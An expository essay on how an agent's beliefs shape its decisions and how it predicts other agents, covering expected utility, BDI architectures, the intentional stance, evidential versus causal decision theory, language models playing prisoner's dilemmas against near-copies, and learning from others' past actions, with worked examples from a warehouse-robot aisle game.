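# Beliefs in agents' decisions and the prediction of other agents' actions

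## Why an agent's decisions depend on its beliefs

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and gains or loses by the results. People, trading programs, warehouse robots and, for many purposes, whole companies are agents. An agent's actions are usually explained by its beliefs and desires. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, and theorists mostly write it as probabilities over facts that the agent cannot observe directly. A desire is what the agent wants, and theorists write desires as utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is for that agent. If other agents share its surroundings, the facts it cannot observe include what they are about to do, so it has to act on some expectation about them. Researchers in decision theory, game theory, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence have studied where such expectations come from and how they should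 affect a choice.

### Why neither belief nor desire is enough

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) used an example to explain the parts of a decision. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish making the omelet. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl and must be either used in the omelet or wasted. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

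| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

An onlooker can't predict what the cook will do from his desires alone or from his beliefs alone. Suppose the onlooker knows only that the cook wants a large omelet, no waste and little washing-up. The cook will break the sixth egg into the bowl if he is sure it is good, throw it away if he is sure it is rotten, and may well use the saucer if he is in doubt. Now suppose the onlooker knows only that the cook thinks the egg is probably good but might not be. A cook who dreads losing his breakfast will use the saucer, one who hates washing up more than he would mind losing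 the omelet will break the egg straight into the bowl, and one who is quite happy with five eggs may just throw the sixth away.

Savage gave these parts exact definitions. A state of the world is a description that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act. In the table, the cook has beliefs about which column he is in and desires about the entries, and he chooses a row.

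### Ramsey, Savage and expected utility

The idea that belief is linked to action goes back at least to Frank Ramsey, who worked in Cambridge in the 1920s. *The Next Swan* explains that, for Ramsey, a belief is a mental state that tends to produce certain actions. He called it "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". On this view, how strongly somebody believes something depends on what they would be disposed to do because of it, not on how strong the conviction feels.

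This makes belief measurable, at least in principle. If a person will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the egg is good, it is natural to say that they believe it is good with probability 0.8. But the price reveals the belief only if we already know how much the person cares about each cent. Someone who is terrified of losing money will bid low for a ticket they think is nearly certain to win. Choices reflect both beliefs and desires, so the theorist has to separate them. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey thought money bets too inexact for this purpose, so he first measured a person's utilities from their preferences and then derived their degrees of belief.

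*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes other ways to separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived a person's probabilities from coherent betting. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived utilities from a person's preferences. Savage, like Ramsey, took neither as given. He derived both together from preferences among acts.

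Savage proved a representation theorem. As *Savage's Theory* (Joyce, 2009) describes it, he laid down a small set of constraints on preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks acts by expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by how probable the person thinks the state that leads to it is. People whose preferences satisfy the constraints choose as if they had calculated this average, even if they haven't.

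Whether people ought to have such preferences is a separate and contested question. Savage asked his readers to consider how they would react if they noticed themselves violating one of his maxims. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, pointed to three decades of experiments in which people often did violate them. Savage's defenders thought this irrelevant because he was describing how people should choose, but Shafer argued that the case for "should" itself relies on assumptions the experiments had refuted. Economists mostly adopted the theory anyway. Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, describes their standard rational agent as one that maximizes subjective expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for changing probabilities given new evidence. One can use expected utility to check whether an agent's acts fit its beliefs without settling this dispute, because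 the check doesn't depend on whether real people pass it.

Savage acknowledged another difficulty, which is that an act in his theory is a complete plan covering every contingency. He summed up this idea with the proverb "look before you leap". Taken literally, it would require a person to choose one policy now, in full detail, for the rest of their life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He advised applying the theory to a small world, such as one egg and one bowl, but admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing it. His theory also cannot represent a person who is unsure about mathematics that they could in principle work out. These limits matter for machines, which have limited time to compute and must often act before they have finished.

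### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, considered a system that schedules aircraft arrivals. The wind can change unpredictably, the system gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some places, and conditions may shift while it is still calculating a landing order. Rao and Georgeff asked what such a system must store to choose sensibly.

No single reading reveals the whole situation, so the system needs a component that represents the likely state of its environment and changes after each reading. Rao and Georgeff called this component the system's beliefs, and it could be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. The system also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which are its desires. Desires can conflict, as when the system is meant to land two aircraft a minute apart and also to maximize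 use of the runway.

So far this is decision theory in software. The new element is intention, the course of action the system has currently settled on. The system stores this plan and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. Reconsidering everything after every change could leave it calculating when it should be acting, while never reconsidering would leave it following plans that no longer make sense. Rao and Georgeff took the idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

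The resulting program runs in a loop. Events arrive in a queue, and readings from the environment update the beliefs. At the start of each cycle, the program reads the queue and generates a list of options. It then deliberates, selecting some of the options and adding them to its intentions. If an intention requires an action at that moment, the program performs the action. It then collects any new events from outside, drops the desires it has achieved and the intentions it can no longer fulfil, and begins again.

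The designer decides how firmly such an agent holds to its intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent lets its desires change as well. OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone was not a reason for it to start over, though it would be for a classical decision theorist.

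According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the belief-desire-intention model has been the basis of much of the research on autonomous agents for thirty years. Part of its appeal is surely that an agent's beliefs are stored in a known place. An engineer who wonders why a scheduling agent did something odd can inspect its belief store.

### Attributing beliefs from outside

An outsider cannot directly inspect the beliefs of most agents. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts from this situation and describes three strategies for predicting a system from the outside. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen if a pot stays on the burner too long. In the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an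 alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method can fail if the clock is broken or exposed to extreme conditions, such as being filled with liquid helium.

When neither the physical stance nor the design stance is practical, one can use the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as that a trusted friend was mistaken. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed.

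People constantly predict each other's actions by attributing beliefs to each other, and it mostly works. It also works on a chess computer. We can predict that the computer won't take a knight if we treat it as knowing that it would lose a rook by doing so. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett compared an Earthling who predicts people this way with a Martian who charts all the physical paths involved. He wrote that the Earthling's success would look marvelous and inexplicable to anybody without this "intentional strategy".

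Dennett went further and held that there is nothing more to being a believer than being reliably predictable in this way. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls any such system an intentional system "whatever its innards". On this view even a thermostat qualifies in a modest way, and Dennett conceded that his arguments had persuaded few people. One can still use the method without accepting his view of belief. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, notes that one can settle whether the stance works in practice without deciding whether the system really has beliefs. That is enough for someone who needs a prediction, but it may not be for someone who wants to know why a system went wrong, since two mechanisms can produce the same behavior until one of them fails.

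### When the surroundings contain other agents

Milch and Koller brought these lines of work together in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, a 2000 paper now available in a later edition (Milch and Koller, 2013). They called predicting what other agents will do "a central problem in many domains". They argued that such predictions require reasoning about an agent's mental states, because its decisions depend on its beliefs and preferences. An observer can also learn about the world from what other agents do, since they often see things the observer cannot.

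One example is an international crisis, loosely based on an earlier research scenario. Iraq may have tested whether an American vaccine against anthrax works, and the United States has not. The Americans start out 80 percent confident that the vaccine is effective. Then a satellite shows a fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant, which is strong evidence that Iraq has begun work on a missile to carry anthrax. Building one would make sense only if Iraq had bought anthrax, and buying anthrax would make sense only if Iraq had found that the vaccine fails. The fire has no physical connection with the vaccine, but it lowers American confidence in it because the Americans reason about what Iraq wants and must have known.

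Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. An agent uses such a model mainly to inform its own decisions. For example, self-driving cars need models of other vehicles, and dialogue systems need models of their users' intentions. Models are most needed when agents have no agreed way to communicate or coordinate.

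A much smaller case has the same structure. Two robots in a warehouse arrive at opposite ends of an aisle too narrow for both. Each must go or wait, and neither can signal to the other. A robot that goes while the other waits gets through and gains 10. If both go, they collide and each loses 20. A robot that waits gets 0 whatever the other does.

| This robot's action | The other waits | The other goes |
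|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

This robot's best action depends on what it expects the other robot to do. If it is sure that the other will wait, it should go, since 10 is better than 0. If it is sure that the other will go, it should wait, since 0 is better than −20. If it is unsure, the best action depends on how likely it thinks the other is to wait. A collision loses twice as much as a clear passage gains, so it should go only if it is fairly confident that the other will wait. Its desires are the same in every case, so the best action changes only because its belief does.

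Savage's scheme can treat the other robot's choice like the egg in the omelet example, because anything the decider is unsure of can go into the description of the state. But an egg is good or rotten regardless of what the cook intends, whereas the other robot has a payoff table just like this robot's, and what it does depends on what it expects *this* robot to do. Sensors can measure its speed, its distance and how quickly it can brake, but not what it will choose, since it is physically able to do either. The intentional stance gets a little further, since the other robot has presumably seen that there is a robot ahead and presumably wants to get through. That still isn't enough to predict its choice, which depends on what it believes about this robot.

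Milch and Koller ran into this obstacle too, and they limited their method to cases in which only one agent makes decisions, though any number of others may observe and reason about it. They wrote that maximizing expected utility is no longer the appropriate rule when several agents make decisions, because the agents are not given probabilities for each other's actions. Game theory can suggest suitable strategies, but they warned that it does not define a unique answer. In the aisle, for example, if the first robot goes and the second waits, neither could have done better by acting differently, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The payoffs alone don't determine which arrangement the robots should choose. If each robot expects the other to wait, both go, and each has acted sensibly given its belief.

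One of two jobs in getting robots to manage such meetings well is to build an agent that forms expectations about the others and uses them when it chooses. The expectations may come from what the others have done before or from what they seem to want and know, but they must be in a form the agent can use to choose an action. Designers who build agents from language models still treat beliefs as a separate part of decision-making. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research on such agents in games under preference, belief and reasoning. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) compared two designs for an agent that plays a number-guessing game. One writes down what it expects its opponent to guess before picking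 its own number, and the other does everything in one step. The two designs did not differ significantly in how closely they matched the depth of human reasoning, so giving an agent a separate step for beliefs does not guarantee that it will play differently.

The other job is to judge whether an agent uses its beliefs, and results alone are a poor guide to that. Suppose a robot goes and collides with another, losing 20. It may have wrongly expected the other to wait, in which case it needs better predictions. Or it may have set off even though it correctly expected the other to go, in which case better predictions would not help. A robot may also expect a collision, go anyway and gain 10 because the other happened to wait. To tell these cases apart, an examiner needs to know what the robot believed as well as what it did and what was at stake. In a program of the kind Rao and Georgeff described,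 the examiner can read the belief from memory. A language model has no such labeled store, and researchers still disagree about whether it has beliefs at all, so the examiner must ask the model what it expects or look for signs of an expectation in its internal workings.

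## Choosing an action from a belief about what others will do

Suppose the robot at one end of the aisle thinks there is a one in five chance that the other robot will go. To turn this belief into an action, it can compare the expected utilities of going and waiting, with the other robot's possible actions as the uncertain states. The formula is:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*b*) × U(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is one of the agent's actions, and the sum runs over every action *b* that the other agent might take. P(*b*) is the probability the agent gives to *b*, and U(*a*, *b*) is the agent's utility when it does *a* and the other does *b*. With several other agents, *b* stands for a combination of their actions. An action is a best response to the agent's belief about what the others will do, even a badly wrong belief, if no other available action has a higher expected utility given that belief.

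### The threshold in the aisle

The other robot goes with probability *p*. If this robot goes, it loses 20 with probability *p* and gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, so going is worth 10 − 30*p* on average. Waiting is worth 0 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, so the robot should go if *p* is below 1/3 and wait if it is above. For example, at *p* = 0.2, going is worth 4, so the robot should go.

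The robot will choose well if its estimate of *p* is on the correct side of 1/3, even if the estimate is inaccurate. The table compares the robot's estimate with the true probability and gives the expected utility the robot loses by acting on the estimate.

| True probability that the other goes | Believed probability | Action | Expected utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Go | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Go | 0 |
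| 0.2 | 0.4 | Wait | 4 |
| 0.32 | 0.4 | Wait | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Go | 8 |

When an error does cross the threshold, the loss is 30 times the distance between the true probability and 1/3, regardless of the size of the error. If the true probability is 0.3, a robot that believes 0.05 is much further off than one that believes 0.35, but the first goes and loses nothing, while the second waits and loses 1. The second robot would still score higher on forecast accuracy.

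### The value of knowing the other's action

Better information is worth having only if it might change what the robot does. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the robot could learn the other's choice before choosing. Four times in five it would learn that the other is waiting, so it would go and gain 10. Otherwise it would wait and get 0. That averages 8, compared with 4 from acting on the belief alone, so the information is worth 4. If getting it would reduce that average by more than 4, perhaps because the robot has to stand idle until a message arrives, the robot should go without it.

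The information is worth most at the threshold, *p* = 1/3. Below 1/3, the robot would have gone anyway, so the information only prevents collisions and is worth 20*p*. Above 1/3, the robot would have waited anyway, so the information only lets it take clear passages it would have missed and is worth 10(1 − *p*). At exactly 1/3, both formulas give about 6.7.

An unreliable signal is worth less and may be worth nothing. If a sensor correctly reports the other's choice 80 percent of the time and *p* is again 0.2, a report of "going" raises the probability to 0.5, so the robot waits. A report of "waiting" lowers it to about 0.06, so the robot goes. Following the sensor yields 5.6 on average, 1.6 more than ignoring it. If the sensor is right only 60 percent of the time, a report of "going" raises the probability to about 0.27. That is still below 1/3, so the robot goes whatever the sensor reports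 and gains nothing from it.

These sums assume that the other robot behaves the same way whether or not this one can see its choice. If the other robot knows that this one will see its choice and give way, it does best by going. This robot would then get 0 each time, less than the 4 it expected without the information.

### Noisy choice

A strict best responder goes every time at *p* = 0.33 and never at *p* = 0.34. Few real agents switch so cleanly. People misjudge values and get distracted, and a language model usually samples its output at random from a distribution. Researchers often represent this with the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

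P(*a*) = exp(β × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*a′*))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *a′*, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the choice depends on expected utility. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to a strict best response. The agent picks the worse action more often when the difference in expected utility is small. With β at 0.5 and *p* at 0.2, going is worth 4 more than waiting, and the robot goes about 88 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.3, going is worth only 1 more, and it goes about 62 percent of the time.

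A single wait at *p* = 0.2 doesn't prove that the robot ignored its belief, since a softmax robot with β at 0.5 waits there about one time in eight. An observer has to look at how the frequency of going changes as the belief changes. The observer also can't infer β from a single frequency, because a robot that goes 62 percent of the time may respond weakly to a large difference in value or strongly to a small one.

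### When beliefs about others drop out

In some decisions the agent's belief about the others makes no difference. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, one player's payoffs are:

| This player's action | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
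| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The other player's payoffs have the same pattern. Defecting gives 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. One action strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the others do, and an action that dominates all the alternatives is a dominant action. If *c* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*c*, which is higher for every possible *c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. If both players defect, they get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

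When only one player has a dominant action, beliefs still matter for the other. The encyclopedia describes a variant like this, in which the second player can predict that the first will defect, but only by knowing the first player's payoffs and believing that the first player is rational.

An agent that chooses by maximin also makes no use of its beliefs about what others will do. It picks the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −20 for a robot that goes and 0 for one that waits, so a maximin robot always waits. It waits even if there is only a 1 percent chance that the other robot will go, when going has an expected value of 9.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that maximin makes more sense in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a rational opponent does try to minimize the agent's score. The robots' game is not zero-sum, because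 the other robot gains nothing from a collision.

Even in zero-sum games, an agent that plans for the worst case can do worse than one that exploits its opponent's weaknesses. Albrecht and Stone describe how early chess programs planned against an opponent who never made mistakes. Researchers then recognized that real players have biases and limited time to calculate, and that a program could do better by exploiting these. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Playing the three moves equally often gives the best worst-case result. But against someone who always plays rock, it wins no more often than it loses, while always playing paper would win every round.

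An agent can also respond well to others without storing any belief about them. For example, a robot might keep only running averages of what it has gained by going and by waiting. If the other robots go a fifth of the time, its average for going will settle near 4, and it will learn to go without representing the number 0.2. Riemer and colleagues argue that the best policy depends on what the others do, but that an agent can carry it out without an explicit model of them. They tested a simple learner of this kind, which stored values for its own moves, in 100-round games of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always repeated one move. It fell short of the best possible result by only 0.083 points per round, where a win was worth 1 point.

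The two robots act differently when the stakes change. Suppose a new cargo raises the loss from a collision from 20 to 50. A robot that believes *p* is 0.2 can immediately recalculate that going is now worth −2, and wait. The robot with the running averages still has its old figure of 4, and will keep choosing to go until it has had enough collisions at the new loss to change that figure. So an examiner can look for a belief by changing the payoffs, keeping the other agent's behavior the same, and seeing whether the agent being tested adjusts before it has any new experience.

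A game with a dominant action is useless for such a test. An agent that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma may have predicted its partner's action correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Riemer and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a task requires an agent to adapt. They pick two partners at random, work out the best response to the first, and calculate how much an agent would lose by using it against the second instead of the best response to the second. In rock-paper-scissors against partners who each repeat one move, the average loss is 1 point per round. In the aisle, if half the other robots always go and half always wait, the average loss is 7.5. In a single prisoner's dilemma, it is 0 because defecting is the best response to every partner.

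With a small change to the dilemma, a player's choice can reveal something about what it expects the other to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player may opt out, which gives both a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, a player who expects the other to cooperate should still defect and take 5, but one who expects the other to defect should opt out, since 2 is better than 1. If the other player will certainly not opt out, defecting is worth more than opting out only when the probability that the other cooperates is above 1/4.

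### When the other's choice is linked to one's own

The probability of the other's action can depend on which action the agent is considering, although so far it has been the same for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. The formula must therefore use the probability of each state *if* the agent performs the act, and theorists disagree about how to read that "if".

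In evidential decision theory, the probability of a state given an act is the ordinary conditional probability, or how likely the state is given the news that the agent performs the act. In causal decision theory, only the act's influence on the state counts. The two readings agree about the student, but they can differ. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

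Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a near-copy of itself. It believes that the two will make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it makes. Evidential theory gives:

- Cooperate: 3 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 3*q*
- Defect: 1 × *q* + 5 × (1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when *q* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At *q* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Causal theory uses the same probability *c* that the other player cooperates for both actions, because this player's action can't change the other's choice. Defecting is then worth 1 + *c* more than cooperating, as before, whatever *q* is.

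*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that this dispute is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the person will leave the clear box, and is empty otherwise. Lewis rewrote the prisoner's dilemma so that each prisoner is offered a thousand dollars and gets a million only if the other prisoner declines the thousand. He observed that one way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does, and that the other prisoner is such a replica, though a rather poor one.

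The theories can disagree even if the partner is a poor replica, whose choice predicts one's own barely better than a coin toss. With Lewis's payoffs, evidential theory favors declining the thousand once the average probability of a match is above 0.5005. The threshold of 5/7 in the smaller game is higher only because the temptation to defect is larger relative to the gain from cooperating.

### The arguments for cooperating with a near-copy

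The simplest argument for cooperating supposes that the other player is an exact copy, which must do whatever the player does. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, and mutual defection, which gives each 1, so cooperating is better. Real partners aren't exact copies, but if their choices correlate strongly enough with the player's, a player who cooperates can still expect more than one who defects.

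Defenders also appeal to results. If many pairs of near-copies play with *q* at 0.9, the cooperators will average about 2.7 and the defectors about 1.4. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, and those who take two with a thousand. Causal theorists can foresee this too, so their advice seems to lead predictably to the poorer result.

A third consideration is that evidential theory doesn't have to explain what causation is, because Richard Jeffrey stated it without using that notion. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory, properly applied, gives the same answer as causal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, known as the tickle defense. An agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of its choice and of the prediction. Once the agent knows what its beliefs and desires are, its choice gives it no further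 evidence about the prediction, so the conditional probabilities no longer favor taking one box. This works only for an agent that knows itself well. Simon Huttegger has noted that the theories may still disagree when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A language model that can't reliably report how it reaches its answers may well be in that position.

### The arguments for defecting

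Lewis held that it is rational to defect no matter how alike the players are and no matter how certain they are of deciding alike. A player's choice doesn't affect what the other player does, and defecting gets the player more whether the other defects or not. In his view, a player who cooperates because it would be a good sign mistakes evidence of a good outcome for a means to it. For example, if one underlying condition causes both an illness and a fondness for some harmless pleasure, giving up the pleasure would remove a sign of the illness without making anyone healthier.

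Causal theorists answer the argument from results by saying that cooperators do better only because they mostly meet other cooperators. If the partner cooperates, a defector gets 5 and a cooperator gets 3. If the partner defects, a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets nothing. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He also constructs a new problem and argues that, in it, an argument from results succeeds against evidential theory. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that the money evidential choosers win doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalize beyond Newcomb problems.

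In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tries to make the causal answer seem less strange by describing versions of Newcomb's problem that somebody could run today. The predictor in these versions uses ordinary statistical patterns and is right often enough for the theories to recommend different choices. Neal thinks one should clearly take both boxes in these cases, and he extends the conclusion to the prisoner's dilemma. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he believes would require simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, the person choosing can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Causal theory then recommends taking one box, because their choice might determine what goes in the box.

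Causal theorists can also grant that it is rational to become the kind of agent that cooperates. Someone who writes one program for two robots that will meet in a prisoner's dilemma causes both robots' choices, and so does better by writing a program that cooperates. On the causal view, each robot would still gain by defecting if it could reconsider when they met.

But causal reasoning has its own problem when no action is dominant. Suppose two near-copies are in the aisle and each expects the other to match its choice with probability 0.9. A robot that leans towards going has evidence that the other will go too, so *p* rises towards 0.9 and the expected value of going falls towards −17. Waiting is worth 0, so the robot leans towards waiting instead, but then *p* falls towards 0.1 and the expected value of going rises towards 7. Philosophers call this decision instability. Evidential theory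 avoids it by comparing −17 for going with 0 for waiting, but two robots that both use it will both wait, at opposite ends of the aisle.

Some theorists reject both sides. An article titled *causal decision theory* defends logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that others may also be running. It criticizes causal theory because a language model following it would disregard the likelihood that another instance of the same model will reason its way to the same answer. Isaac Levi objected to the assumption that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts while still deciding among them. Evidential theory needs such probabilities to define its conditional probabilities. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for its own acts, but that causal theory does not need them. After 57 years, by Neal's count, there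 is still no consensus.

### What language models do with a similar partner

Copies are common among language-model agents, since thousands may run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models in a single prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximize its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and went back to defecting above that.

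The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was self-interested. The models often cited their own payoff at every level of stated similarity, and they argued more often that similar reasoners will choose alike as that similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends.

One can't check these switching points against 5/7, because "80 percent similar" doesn't determine *q*. In the reasoning the researchers examined, models most often assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect. With the payoffs used here, that assumption would make cooperation worth 3 times the similarity and defection worth 1, so the threshold would fall to 1/3. When the researchers said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro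 and Gemma 4 31B, mostly disregarded it. The other models' choices are therefore weak evidence that they had a considered belief about how their partner would act.

An examiner who wants to know whether such an agent acts on its beliefs has to ask how likely it thinks its partner is to cooperate, both overall and given each of the agent's own actions. For example, an agent might put the overall probability at 0.5, but at 0.9 if it cooperates itself and 0.1 if it defects. Under evidential decision theory it should cooperate, because its expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Causal decision theory uses the overall probability for both actions, so the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 3, and the agent should defect. The examiner can't call either choice a failure to act on the belief without first choosing between the theories. If all three probabilities are the same, the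 agent should defect under both theories.

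## Predicting other agents from their past actions

The aisle robot needs to estimate *p*, the probability that the other robot will go. If the two robots meet repeatedly, it can do this from what the other did at earlier meetings. Every such estimate assumes something about how the other robot's past actions relate to its future ones, and its accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Counting past actions

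The simplest assumption is that the other robot has a fixed chance of going at each meeting, like a weighted coin. In 1951 George Brown proposed a procedure that uses this assumption, which game theorists call fictitious play. A player counts how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays a best response. It then observes what the other does, adds one to the matching count, and repeats. The prediction is:

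P(*b*) = N(*b*) / Σ N(*b′*)

Here N(*b*) is the count for action *b*, and the sum runs over all the other player's actions. A player with no record would have to divide zero by zero, so it can start with a small count for each action. Suppose the aisle robot starts with one "go" and one "wait". It first predicts that the other robot will go with probability 1/2, which makes going worth −5, so it waits. If the other robot also waits, the probability falls to 1/3, and going and waiting are worth the same. If the other robot waits again, the probability falls to 1/4 and going is worth 2.5, so the aisle robot goes.

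Plain counts ignore the order of events. Suppose the other robot alternates, going at one meeting and waiting at the next. It goes half the time, so a robot that uses plain counts will usually wait. A robot that separately counts what the other does after going and after waiting will soon predict it almost perfectly, and can gain 10 at every second meeting.

However, keeping separate counts for each sequence of recent meetings requires a lot of data. Each meeting in the aisle has four possible outcomes, so a robot needs 64 sets of counts to cover every sequence of the last three meetings and 1,024 to cover the last five. Most of those 1,024 sets will stay empty for a long time.

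### Bayesian inference over types

A robot can learn faster if it already knows something about the robots it may meet. Suppose the warehouse has bought equal numbers from two makers. One maker's robots are assertive and go 80 percent of the time, while the other's are cautious and go 20 percent of the time. The robot can't tell them apart by sight. "Assertive" and "cautious" are types here, meaning hypotheses about another agent that specify how it behaves. In 1967, John Harsanyi introduced games in which players hold beliefs about each other's types.

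The robot starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. Its prediction is the average of the two types' chances of going, weighted by their probabilities, which is also 0.5. It therefore waits. Suppose the other robot waits too. By Bayes's rule, the robot multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have waited:

- Assertive: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- Cautious: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

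It then divides both by their sum so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.2 for assertive and 0.8 for cautious. The new prediction is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is just below the threshold of 1/3, so going is worth 0.4 and the robot's best action has switched after one observation. If the other robot waits again, the probability that it is assertive falls to 1/17, and the prediction falls to about 0.24.

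| Waits seen in a row | Predicted chance of going, from types | Predicted chance of going, from counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The two methods give similar predictions at first, but then diverge. The prediction from types can't fall below 0.2, because no type on the list goes less often than that. If the other robot waits twice and then goes, the prediction from types returns to 0.32, so the robot should still go next time, but the prediction from counts rises to 0.4, so the robot should wait.

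### What each method takes for granted

Albrecht and Stone sort the ways of modelling another agent into several families. Four of these start mainly from a record of actions.

| Method | What it predicts | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | The probability of each next action | The form of the model, and usually the parts of the history that matter |
| Type-based reasoning | The probability of each next action | A list of complete behaviors, with prior probabilities |
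| Classification | A label, such as "aggressive", or a number | Usually records of past interactions to learn from |
| Plan recognition | A goal, and the steps towards it | A library of plans, or a model of what actions do |

Policy reconstruction builds a model of how the other agent chooses, and fictitious play is its standard example. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history. The hard part is deciding which parts of the history the model should use. Chakraborty and Stone's method makes separate predictions from the last action, the last two, the last three and so on. It then uses the shortest stretch of history that predicts about as well as the longest. Carmel and Markovitch instead looked for the smallest automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, that would have produced all the actions observed so far.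 Their approach suits an agent that always does the same thing after the same history, but not one that makes random mistakes.

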